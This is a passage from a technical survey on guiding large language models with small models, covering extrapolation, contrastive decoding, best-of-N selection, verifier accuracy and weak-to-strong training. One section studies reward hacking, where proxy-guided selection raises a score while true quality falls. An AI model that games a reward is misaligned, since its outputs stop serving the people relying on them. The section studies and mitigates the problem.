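Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, combine weight extrapolation with contrastive decoding, for tasks with little training data. They fine-tune a model for two epochs and extrapolate from the checkpoint after the first epoch through the one after the second. At each token, they then push the extrapolated model's logits further from those of the ordinary fine-tuned model:

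s = s_extrapolated + λ(s_extrapolated − s_fine-tuned)

The tests covered Chinese legal questions, arithmetic and logic, and each model was trained ten times per task. The table gives average accuracy over the three tasks.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Extrapolation only | Contrastive decoding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 49.8 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.2 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
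| Qwen2-7B | 64.3 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 58.5 |

The gains are small but consistent. The combination improved the fine-tuned model in 117 of 120 runs, and extrapolation alone did so in 102.

The reason the combination works is less clear. If logits changed linearly, the contrast would have the same effect as multiplying α by 1 + λ, so a better choice of α would do just as well. The best values of α are also puzzlingly small. On the logic task, three of the four models did best with α between 0.001 and 0.008, and Qwen2-7B with an even smaller value. By the first-order argument, moving the weights less than 1% further than the second epoch did should hardly change the model, yet extrapolation raised accuracy on that task by about 1 to 1.7 points. Tao and colleagues chose α on separate development questions, which should have removed gains due only to lucky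 settings.

They attribute the contrast to shared errors. Suppose the extrapolated model's logit is off by e and the weaker model's by ke, where k is greater than 1. The combined error is then (1 − λ(k − 1))e, or 0.75e when λ = 0.5 and k = 1.5. But if the two models' errors are independent, the combined error for the same values is typically about 1.68 times the extrapolated model's own.

A smaller model is less likely to make the same errors as the larger one. When Tao and colleagues contrasted the extrapolated Qwen2-7B with a fine-tuned 1.5B model, the result scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned 7B model on law and logic, but 7.7 points lower on arithmetic. In two of the arithmetic runs, accuracy dropped from about 57% to about 16%.

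### Extrapolating the training of reasoning models

Later work extrapolates from reasoning models partway through RLVR to avoid the rest of the training. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models on mathematics for 500 steps, then tried to match the resulting accuracy using only the first 75 or 100. Their method, RELEX, uses every checkpoint from those early steps. For each weight matrix, it finds the single direction that accounts for most of the change, fits a straight line to the progress along that direction, and extends the line. They compared RELEX's scores on the MATH test with those of ExPO and of methods that extend a line through two checkpoints' weights or logits.

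| Model | Before training | ExPO | Two-point, weights | Two-point, logits | RELEX | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 67.7 | 70.4 | 64.9 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 81.8 | 87.4 | 88.5 |

ExPO reached 79% to 87% of the gain from full training with 15% to 20% of the steps. Much of that gain probably came from the training steps rather than the extrapolation, because accuracy rises fastest early in training. RELEX's prediction for step 100 of the 1.5B model, only 25 steps beyond its data, already scored 67.8.

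The two-point methods apply the same formula to weights and to logits, so they would score the same if logits changed linearly with the weights. Extending the weights scored 3.6 to 5.5 points higher than extending the logits, so the nonlinearity seems to matter in practice. Wang and colleagues had more success extending logits, which raised a 1.5B model's average score on four mathematics and coding tests from 44.8% with standard training to 46.7%.

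In both studies, extrapolating too far lowered accuracy, which matches the overshoot in the one-dimensional example. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the weights at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at a predicted step of about 900 (α = 2) and then fell. Wei and colleagues used RELEX to extrapolate from the 8B model's first 50 steps. The extrapolated model scored 86.2% at a predicted step 400, 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000, far below the 8B model's score before any training.

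RELEX can nearly match a trained model's accuracy without accurately predicting its weights. For the 1.5B model at step 500, the predicted weights had moved 2.7 times as far as the real ones, and in a only loosely similar direction (a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction). The two models' accuracy was still almost identical.

To limit the drift, Wang and colleagues alternate between training and extrapolation, so that each new stretch of training corrects the direction. With 20 training steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, their model scored above 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 training steps, while standard training needed about 1,100. They also compared the two methods at four fixed numbers of training steps. Alternation did better on all three mathematics tests each time, but worse on coding twice.

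## When does guidance from a small model make a large model worse?

Guidance improved the large model in most of the experiments described so far, but it made some models worse. This has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The simplest cause is that the small model can't tell the large model's good answers from its bad ones.

### A guide that can't rank the answers

To see how much a guide's ranking ability matters in best-of-N, assume that its score and the true quality are jointly normal with correlation r. Each then follows a bell curve, and average quality changes in a straight line with the score. On average, the chosen answer is better than a randomly picked one by

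gain = r × m_N

measured in standard deviations of quality. Here m_N is the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64. Best-of-16 therefore gains 0.53 standard deviations when r = 0.3 and nothing when r = 0. When r = −0.2, it loses 0.35.

The share of answer pairs in which a guide scores the better answer higher is often easier to measure than the correlation r. In the same statistical model, that share is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, so a correlation of 0.3 means ranking about 60% of pairs correctly. One of the small draft models in Li and colleagues' speculative sampling experiment ranked only 43% correctly, which corresponds to r = −0.22. If it ranked a large model's answers equally badly, using it for best-of-16 would lower their quality by about 0.39 standard deviations.

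How much a guide helps depends on how well its scores correlate with quality among a single model's answers to a single question. This correlation can be much lower than the correlation across answers from many models. For example, suppose the guide's score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the answers' quality also has a standard deviation of 1, then r = 0.71 and best-of-16 improves quality by 1.25. If a better model's answers have a standard deviation of only 0.3, r falls to 0.29 and the improvement falls to 0.15, even though the guide's errors are no larger.

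The errors probably also grow on harder tasks, because a small model may be unable to follow the argument it is scoring. When an answer is unfinished, the log-ratio reflects the small model's chances of completing it successfully, not the large model's.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Variation in Verification*, using verifiers, which are models that reason about a solution and then accept or reject it. They had GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2B to 72B parameters check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot, while strong models were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake.

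Suppose the large model is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its right answers. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to 92% if the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong ones, but only to 82% if it rejects 17%. Filtering lowers accuracy if the verifier accepts a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. This can happen, since Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers did worse than chance on hard natural-language reasoning problems.

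Difficult problems also led verifiers to reject more correct answers. Many verifiers solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so their own mistakes could make them reject a correct solution. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in step-by-step checks of very difficult mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, a relatively weak verifier there, marked most steps as correct and failed to identify errors in stronger models' solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were better verifiers, but they too found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in the two stronger models' solutions.

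A larger verifier doesn't always solve the problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was little better than Qwen2.5-7B at verifying strong models' answers in mathematics, and that filtering the answers with either one gained at most about ten points.

These results concern verifiers that write out a verdict, and a log-ratio might behave differently. A small pair can rank solutions to a problem without being able to solve it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a 1B model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked a real cycle above a false one 99.3% of the time on new networks, although the model never wrote a correct cycle itself.

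A small model can guide a large one even on problems it usually fails to solve itself. Tuning can rank right answers above wrong ones by a margin of 2 in the log-ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities just by multiplying the probability of the right answer by e², or about 7.4. If the small model originally wrote a right answer once in a billion attempts, it will still almost never write one. In a more practical example, the 8B guide helped a 70B model with mathematics although it solved only about a quarter of the problems itself.

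In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tuned a 2B Gemma model with DPO and used its log-ratio to rank pairs of answers from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B. An explicit reward model, built from the same 2B model but trained only to output a score, matched GPT-4's preferences more often than the log-ratio did. So part of the log-ratio's error came from the type of score rather than the size of the guide.

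One remedy is to train the guide on labelled answers from the large model it will judge. Zhang and colleagues did this for long reasoning and gained only about one percentage point on average, so this training may not help much if the answers are too difficult for the small model.

### Pushing the score too far

In the joint normal model, sampling more answers always helps as long as r is positive. With a real guide, sampling more can hurt, because among the highest-scoring answers, higher scores may go with lower quality.

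For example, suppose a guide ranks 95% of the large model's answers perfectly but gives its highest scores to the other 5%, which are worthless. Let the quality of each correctly ranked answer equal its percentile in the guide's ranking, from 0 to 0.95, and let the worthless answers have a quality of 0. Best-of-N then gives the following results.

| Answers sampled | Chance of choosing a worthless answer | Average quality |
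|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 8 | 34% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.04 |

This guide would rank about 90% of random pairs correctly, so it would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test. But best-of-64 sampling almost always selects one of the rare outputs that the guide misjudges.

Over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking, occurs when true quality falls while the score keeps rising. To study it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained proxy reward models on its preference labels, a method that later researchers adopted. As they selected more strongly for the proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell.

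Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain why this pattern is so common. They replace each answer's proxy score with its percentile u, as in the example above. The percentile of the answer that best-of-N chooses then has density N·u^(N−1), which shifts steadily towards the top as N grows. They prove that the average true quality can change direction at most once as N grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

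Their main experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, using 44M-parameter proxies to choose among answers from a 1.4B-parameter model. The proxies were trained on the preferences of AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human judgements, whose score served as the gold score. The training sets ranged from 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. The test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In cases where the gold score peaked and then fell as N, the number of answers the proxy chose among, increased, choosing the right N kept the best result. If a proxy disagrees with the gold score throughout, it is best not to select at all.

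*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern on arithmetic word problems, which have right answers: accuracy under ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of samples increased. The proposed cause is that the reward model misjudges answers unlike those it was trained on, and drawing more samples produces more such answers.

There is less direct evidence about log-ratios. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, best-of-16 and beam search made Llama-2-7B chat's summaries worse. This looks like over-optimisation, but tree search with the same guide improved the summaries. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced chunk-level search, warn that more candidates and shorter chunks make over-optimisation more likely.

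The most direct remedy is to find out where quality peaks and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune does this with a sample of answers that have both a guide score and a trusted quality score. With r_t(u) for the true quality at percentile u, it finds the N for which

∫₀¹ r_t(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The left-hand side is the rate at which average quality changes with N. In the invented example, the solution is 3.94, which rounds to 4, the number of samples that did best in the table.

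A gentler method is soft best-of-N, which samples N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). If three answers score 0, 1 and 2 and λ = 1, their chances are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Setting λ to zero ignores the scores, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. At the λ that gives the highest quality, the correlation between quality and the guide's ranking is zero among the answers the method would choose. A good overall correlation therefore isn't enough, because as selection gets stronger, the guide must still be able to rank the few answers near the top.

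Khalaf and colleagues tried this in a synthetic test where they reversed the ranking of the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved roughly 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-N. However, choosing λ or N this way requires trusted quality scores from people or an expensive judge. The best setting may also change with the large model or the kind of question.

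*From Curiosity to Caution* instead uses a pessimistic score, called caution, to guard against answers that the reward model is likely to rate incorrectly. With this score, accuracy on the arithmetic problems kept improving as the number of samples grew.

### Interrupted reasoning

Even if nobody selects for a score, a small model that writes part of the large model's reasoning can do harm, because the large model may follow a bad suggestion or lose track of a correct argument. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested how well 15 open models of 1.5B to 32B parameters handled text they hadn't written.

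The recovery test used questions that a model could already answer. The researchers kept the start of its correct reasoning, then inserted the first fifth of its reasoning about a different question. The model had to return to the original problem and finish it. The table shows some of the results for questions that every model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. The benchmark column gives each model's ordinary average score in mathematics.

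| Model | Mathematics benchmark | Recovery, mathematics | Recovery, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 77.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 46.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 43.0 |

On average, the models recovered from the interruption 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. Ordinary benchmark scores predicted recovery poorly. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics score of the 15 models, but when interrupted it failed on two-thirds of the questions it could otherwise answer reliably.

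Interruptions did the most damage at the start, before the model had restated the problem. When Li and Goyal left the model's first paragraph in place, average recovery exceeded 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues' logit offset worked better when they left the first 100 tokens unguided.

The other test measured whether models could use good guidance. For each of ten models, Li and Goyal chose mathematics questions that the model solved at most once in eight attempts, and began its reasoning with 20% to 80% of the reasoning of a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B. On the questions that were hard for all ten, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On each model's own set of hard questions, the average success rate was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the inserted passages already contained the right answer. Sometimes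 a model rejected that answer and gave a wrong one.

Neither test exactly matches guidance by a small model. A small model would normally write about the right question, so the distraction test is harsher than most real guidance. The helpful guides in the second test were stronger than the models they guided. If a large model can seldom build on even a stronger model's correct reasoning, a small model is unlikely to help it with problems far beyond the large model's ability. It might still help with problems that the large model solves some of the time.

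Training can make recovery easier. Li and Goyal tuned 1.5B and 3B models on correct reasoning from AM-Thinking-32B, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning raised recovery by 15.3% to 28.9%, but benchmark scores by only 5.4% to 7.6%. They suggest that reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering, whereas supervised tuning shows it only successful ones.

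This remedy changes the weights of the model being guided, which inference-time methods are supposed to avoid. A user who can't retrain the large model could choose one that recovers well, leave the start of its reasoning alone, or put the advice in the prompt as a suggestion. The user could also train the partner, since Allspark's trained partner avoided most of the losses that untrained partners caused.

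### Unfamiliar text

The log-ratio also becomes less reliable when the large model's text is unlike anything the small pair learned from.

In an extreme case, Razin and colleagues trained models of 1B to 1.5B parameters to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. The models' implicit rewards ranked every pair correctly in the original wording, but only about 2% of pairs after the researchers paraphrased the answers, far worse than guessing. Explicit reward models trained on the same data still ranked every paraphrased pair correctly.

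The difference comes from how each model computes its score. An explicit reward model reads the whole answer and computes a score from its hidden state, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. A log-ratio adds up changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. Different wordings of the same idea compete for probability in the same contexts, so making one more likely can make another less likely. Training on a preferred answer can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of it.

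The result was less dramatic on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, using six models of up to 8B parameters. The log-ratio was generally less accurate than the explicit reward model when they kept the subject but changed the wording, by paraphrasing the test answers or translating them into French or Spanish. It did as well or better when they changed the subject from general chat to mathematics and code.

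Lin and colleagues compared explicit reward models with the log-ratio on preference data from different sources, using models of 2B and 7B parameters. The two did about equally well on data like the training data. On data from other sources, the explicit reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the log-ratio's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and at most 7%. These results favour the log-ratio less than those of Razin and colleagues, because it also did worse when the subject changed from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles.

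An average loss of 3% wouldn't ruin a good guide, but it matters more when the guide is barely better than chance. Small errors can also build up over a long answer. Suppose each token's log-ratio contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true difference between two answers' total scores is 1. The guide ranks the answers correctly 92% of the time if both are 25 tokens long, but only 64% of the time if both are 400 tokens long.

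A user who selects among complete answers can replace the log-ratio with an explicit reward model. Lin and colleagues compared the two in training by labelling new answers with each and tuning a 2B model on them for two rounds. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% before these rounds to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the log-ratio. But the explicit reward model has to be trained separately, while pairs of small language models are often available for free. It also doesn't supply the next-token probabilities that logit addition uses.

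### Inherited faults

Even a guide that works as intended can make a large model worse, because tuning may have taught the guide the wrong behaviour. The same arithmetic can reinforce a large model's safety training or weaken it, depending on how the guide was tuned.

A more common fault is a bias toward long answers. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a slight preference for elaboration can add up. If tuning raised the log-probability of each token in a long explanation by an average of 0.01, an extra 300 tokens would raise the score by 3, which could easily outweigh a real difference in quality. Length-controlled win rates don't rule this out, because they adjust the evaluation without shortening the answers. Tests of a guide should therefore report answer length before and after guidance. Users can also compare answers of similar length or subtract a penalty for each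 token, though too large a penalty will favour incomplete answers.

A less capable guide can also make the large model less capable. Zhou and colleagues describe logit addition and best-of-N as mostly interpolating between the weak model and the strong one. If so, moving towards a weaker guide makes the large model worse. Their results only partly fit this description. Best-of-N improved all five large models with Zephyr as the guide and four of the five with Tulu, although both guides were weaker than most of those models. In proxy-tuning on code, the guided models improved but mostly did worse than the small guide alone.

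Some faults are hard to find by inspecting the training data. Small models that Li and Goyal tuned on reasoning by AM-Thinking-32B were worse at recovering from interruptions than those tuned on reasoning by QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, even though the training data contained only correct solutions and the models had similar scores in ordinary mathematics. A small guide that learned from a larger model might likewise pick up weaknesses that nobody notices until it is used.

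### Checks before using a guide

Developers can check much of this with a small test before deployment. The most useful data are the large model's own answers to questions like those it will receive, with several answers per question and a quality label for each. The labels can come from answer keys, people or a stronger judge. If the guide ranks 60% of 400 independent answer pairs correctly, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the guide is clearly better than chance. If its accuracy is close to 50%, a better search algorithm won't make it useful.

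The user can use the same answers to decide how many samples the guide should choose from. With 64 labelled answers per question, the user can repeatedly draw random groups of 4, 8, 16 or 32, take the answer the guide scores highest in each, and plot their average quality against group size. If quality peaks at eight, there is no reason to generate more samples. This only tests best-of-N, so chunk-level search and logit addition need separate trials at several strengths, with the unguided model included each time for comparison.

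To check whether a guide is too sensitive to wording, the user can paraphrase good and bad answers and see whether the guide still ranks them the same way. If the guide writes part of the reasoning or corrects the final answer, the user can test it on questions the large model already gets right and count how many answers become wrong. Net scores like those for Aligner can hide such losses.

If a reliable but resource-intensive check is available, the user doesn't have to trust the small model on every answer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a policy with two thresholds. The program accepts answers that the weak verifier scores above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the strong verifier. This is the best policy if the weak verifier is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 would pass the strong check, and likewise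 for other scores.

However, calibration doesn't make the weak verifier useful. If 70% of all answers are right and it scores every answer at 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The user would have to treat every answer the same way.

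## How does this differ from training a strong model on weak supervision?

A weak model can also improve a strong one by supplying its training labels. In 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, strong models trained on weaker models' labels outperformed those weaker models. Many inference-time methods are also called "weak-to-strong", but they get their gains in a different way, and success with one approach is weak evidence that the other will work.

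### Learning from flawed labels

The training experiment compares three models. The weak supervisor labels the examples, and the strong student trains on those labels. The strong ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes a version for preference data. Researchers tune a weak and a strong model on true preferences. They then use the tuned weak model to predict which answer is better in a separate set of pairs, and tune the original strong model on those predictions.

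The student can beat its supervisor if it learns the task that the labels imperfectly describe instead of learning the supervisor's mistakes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that pretraining makes this possible. In their simplified mathematical model, the correct label depends on how far an input lies along some direction v\*. The weak supervisor uses a somewhat different direction, and the student has to learn a direction w. Near v\*, the gradient of the student's training loss satisfies

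⟨∇L(w), w − v\*⟩ ≥ μd² − φd

where d is the student's distance from v\*, μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards v\*, and φ limits how much the weak labels distort that pull. The right-hand side is positive when d is greater than φ/μ, so training moves the student towards the truth until it is about that close. If μ = 1 and φ = 0.2, the guarantee runs out at a distance of 0.2. By the same inequality, a supervisor in this region is already within φ/μ of the truth, so the inequality alone guarantees an improvement only over supervisors outside it.

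The student also has to start near v\*. From a random start in a high-dimensional space, it learns essentially nothing about this kind of task, even from correct labels. Yao and colleagues prove that the favourable region extends at least 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around v\*, depending on the task, and in simulations it reached about 50 degrees. They also tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo families of language models. Early checkpoints did not outperform their weak supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly later in pretraining.

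### What changes, and what remains

| | Training on weak labels | Guidance at inference time |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The strong model's weights | The large model's outputs |
| Source of any gain over the weak model | What the strong model generalises from flawed labels | What the large model can already do, once the guide selects or shifts its outputs |
| After removing the weak model | The gain remains | The gain disappears |
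| Usual starting point for measuring the gain | The weak supervisor | The unguided large model |

A guided model that beats its guide does so by combining the guide's preferences with knowledge the large model already had, not by learning to ignore the guide's errors. A student trained on thousands of weak labels may not learn errors that follow no pattern. A guided model can't filter them out this way, because the guide's errors affect each answer directly. Either approach can pass on errors that do follow a pattern, such as a preference for long answers.

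Removing a guide restores the original model exactly, and users can change the guide's strength or swap it for another. Training leaves its effects in the weights, including any damage. In one test from *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), fine-tuning a 7B Qwen2.5 model on a 3B model's answers lowered the larger model's accuracy from 80.4% to 75.3% on arithmetic word problems and from 71.8% to 67.6% on general knowledge.

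### Gap closed and performance gap recovered

Studies of both approaches report how much of a gap they close, but they measure different gaps. Let R be the score of the guided or trained model, L the score of the large model before any help, W the score of the weak model, and C the score of the large model after direct training on good data. Then

gap closed = (R − L) / (C − L)

performance gap recovered = (R − W) / (C − W)

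Liu and colleagues' proxy-tuning results for writing Python functions show how much these can differ. Both rows use the same 7B code model as the guide.

| Large model | L | W | R | C | Gap closed | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% | −33% |
| 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 9% |

Guidance nearly doubled the 13B model's score, closing most of the gap. But the guided model still scored lower than its guide, so the other figure is negative. Which row is the better result depends on the measure.

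The two measures agree when R equals C (both are 100%) and when the untuned large model and the weak model have the same score. If the large model starts above the weak one, performance gap recovered gives the higher figure. Suppose W = 50, L = 60 and C = 80. A large model that learns nothing stays at 60, which counts as 33% of the gap recovered and 0% of the gap closed. If training lowers its score to 55, the figures are 17% and −25%.

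Something like this happened in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, where the 7B Qwen2.5 model's average win rate fell from 35.2% to 23.4% after it trained on answers from a 3B model that had not been through the experiment's preference tuning. The 3B model's own average was 23.1%, so the student lost a third of its score but still finished slightly above its supervisor. Burns and colleagues' measure is suited to testing whether a student can outperform its supervisor, but someone deciding whether to use a weak model at all also needs to know whether the strong model would do better without it.

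### When training costs less

Guidance adds computation to every answer. Running two 7B models alongside a 70B model adds 14 billion parameters, or 20%, to the number used for each token. Alongside a 13B model, the same pair more than doubles that number. With W × K = 16, chunk-level search makes the large model write about sixteen times as much text as one answer. Two 7B models then score all of it, which takes about as much computation as three more answers from the 70B model. A 7B corrector that reads a draft from the 70B model and writes an answer of the same length adds roughly 20% to the computation, and the user has to wait for both the draft and the correction.

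Training a large model takes computation once, while guiding it with a small model at inference time adds computation to every answer. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. Suppose a team has 100 million tokens of tuning data and can tune either a 70B model or a 7B guide. Tuning the guide saves about as much computation as the 70B model would use to generate 270 million tokens. If answers average 500 tokens, a logit offset that adds 20% to the computation for each answer uses up that saving after 2.7 million answers. Search with sixteen samples per answer uses it up after about 30,000.

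These estimates leave out prompt processing and the extra memory for the small models. They also assume supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute, because the model has to generate many long attempts while it trains, so guidance would keep its advantage for longer. Training also has to be repeated for each new preference or large model, while a guide can sometimes serve several. Liang and colleagues designed Allspark around this saving, since training their partner never requires text from the large model. They acknowledge that the operator then has to keep both models running for every user.

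### Training on what changed in the small model

Some recent methods combine the two approaches by using the small pair's log-ratio as a training signal for the large model, so the pair is not needed after training.

Two of them start from on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model supplies a probability distribution for each next token. Training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's. Because the student wrote the text, it gets feedback on the situations it actually reaches. But if the student is already better than the teacher, copying the teacher can make it worse.

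Feng and colleagues avoid this in their method, Direct-OPD, by using the change in the teacher during reinforcement learning. They train a model P_θ, which starts as a copy of P_L, to maximise

E[log P_S+(y | x) − log P_S(y | x)] − α · KL(P_θ ‖ P_L)

The average is over answers that P_θ generates. Apart from the constant α, the optimum is the same distribution that inference-time guidance is meant to sample from. Imitating a 1.5B teacher made a 7B model worse at AIME 2024, but training on the teacher's log-ratio improved it. The results for all three students, over 32 attempts per problem, are below.

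| Model | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B teacher (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Direct-OPD) | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (Direct-OPD) | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B (Direct-OPD) | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |

The 4B and 7B students started out scoring higher than the teacher on both contests, so their gains came from a teacher that was weaker at the task.

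Feng and colleagues also compared this route with reinforcement learning on the 7B model itself. Training for 1,500 steps on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours for the 1.5B model and about 320 hours for the 7B model. Transferring the change took another 4 hours on 8 GPUs, so the small model's training and the transfer together used about 5,150 GPU-hours, compared with about 10,240 for training the 7B model directly. The transfer also gave better accuracy for the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The often-quoted four hours excludes the small model's training, but a team that already has a suitable pair, or wants to reuse one for several students, needs to run only the transfer.

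The best fixed strength for the KL penalty, α, differed between students, and a higher average log-ratio did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust α during training, within set limits. They raise it by 1% after a batch with a positive average log-ratio and lower it by 1% after a batch with a negative one. This discourages the student from producing text where the log-ratio is large but meaningless.

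Their practical version also simplifies the objective by crediting each token only with its own log-ratio. This probably preserves the mismatch from the earlier example of two solution methods, because a high score for succeeding with a method falls on later tokens and so doesn't affect the choice of method.

In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (W2S-OPD), Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train the student towards the logit-addition formula itself. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original large model with the small pair's logit offset added at each token of the student's answer.

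The student was Qwen3-8B in its ordinary mode, without long reasoning. The experiments used three kinds of contrast. The first compared a 4B model after reinforcement learning with the same model before it, as in the other methods. The second subtracted a 0.6B model's logits from a 4B model's, with no extra training of either. The third used a single 4B model, given a correct hint in one copy of the prompt and a wrong hint in the other. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics contests.

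| Contrast | Better small model, without hints | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 17.0 | 51.8 |
| 4B and 0.6B | 14.9 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| 4B with correct and wrong hints | 14.9 | 17.0 | 18.4 |

The top row has the largest gain, but the 4B expert was far better at mathematics than the 8B student, so it was weaker only in the sense of being smaller. Imitating the expert directly brought the student to 46.5%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the subtraction. On three programming tests, W2S-OPD raised the student's average from 57.6% to 60.9%, slightly below the expert's 61.5%.

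The 4B and 0.6B pair is a better test of weak guidance because the student started with higher scores than either model. The student's scores rose by 1.4 to 11.1 points across the mathematics contests and by an average of 1.2 points in programming. Replacing the 0.6B model with a 1.7B one reduced the average mathematics score from 23.0% to 21.7%, perhaps because the 1.7B model differs less from the 4B model.

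Scoring with three frozen models instead of one made each training step only 20% slower, because generating the student's answers takes up most of the step. The 100 training steps would take about 29 hours on two GPUs, not counting any training of the small models.

All these methods keep the small models fixed. *WDL-OPD* (2026) is less closely related because it trains a second model alongside the student and treats a weaker checkpoint as a record of earlier training rather than as a teacher.

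### Using the small pair for preference tuning

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, use the log-ratio without having the large model write anything during training. They take a fixed set of answers and train the large model to change each answer's probability in proportion to the change in the small model. Their method, WSPO, minimises the average of

(1/|y|) · [γ log(P_θ(y | x) / P_L(y | x)) − log(P_S+(y | x) / P_S(y | x))]²

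where |y| is the length of the answer. With γ = 1, the large model should change as much as the small one did. With γ = 0.1, an answer that tuning made twice as likely in the small model should become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely in the large one. The answers don't need preference labels, because the small pair supplies the judgement. Zhu and colleagues found that even the rejected answers from a preference dataset worked as training text.

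They first tested the method with an exactly measurable reward that favoured summaries 20 to 30 units long. Transferring the change from a 1.5B model to a 7B model worked about as well as reinforcement learning on the 7B model. They then tested the method on general instructions, using AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a model judges answers to users' requests.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate |
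|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B Instruct | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B Instruct after DPO | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct | 30.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct after DPO | 32.1 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct after WSPO | 47.0 | 49.6 |

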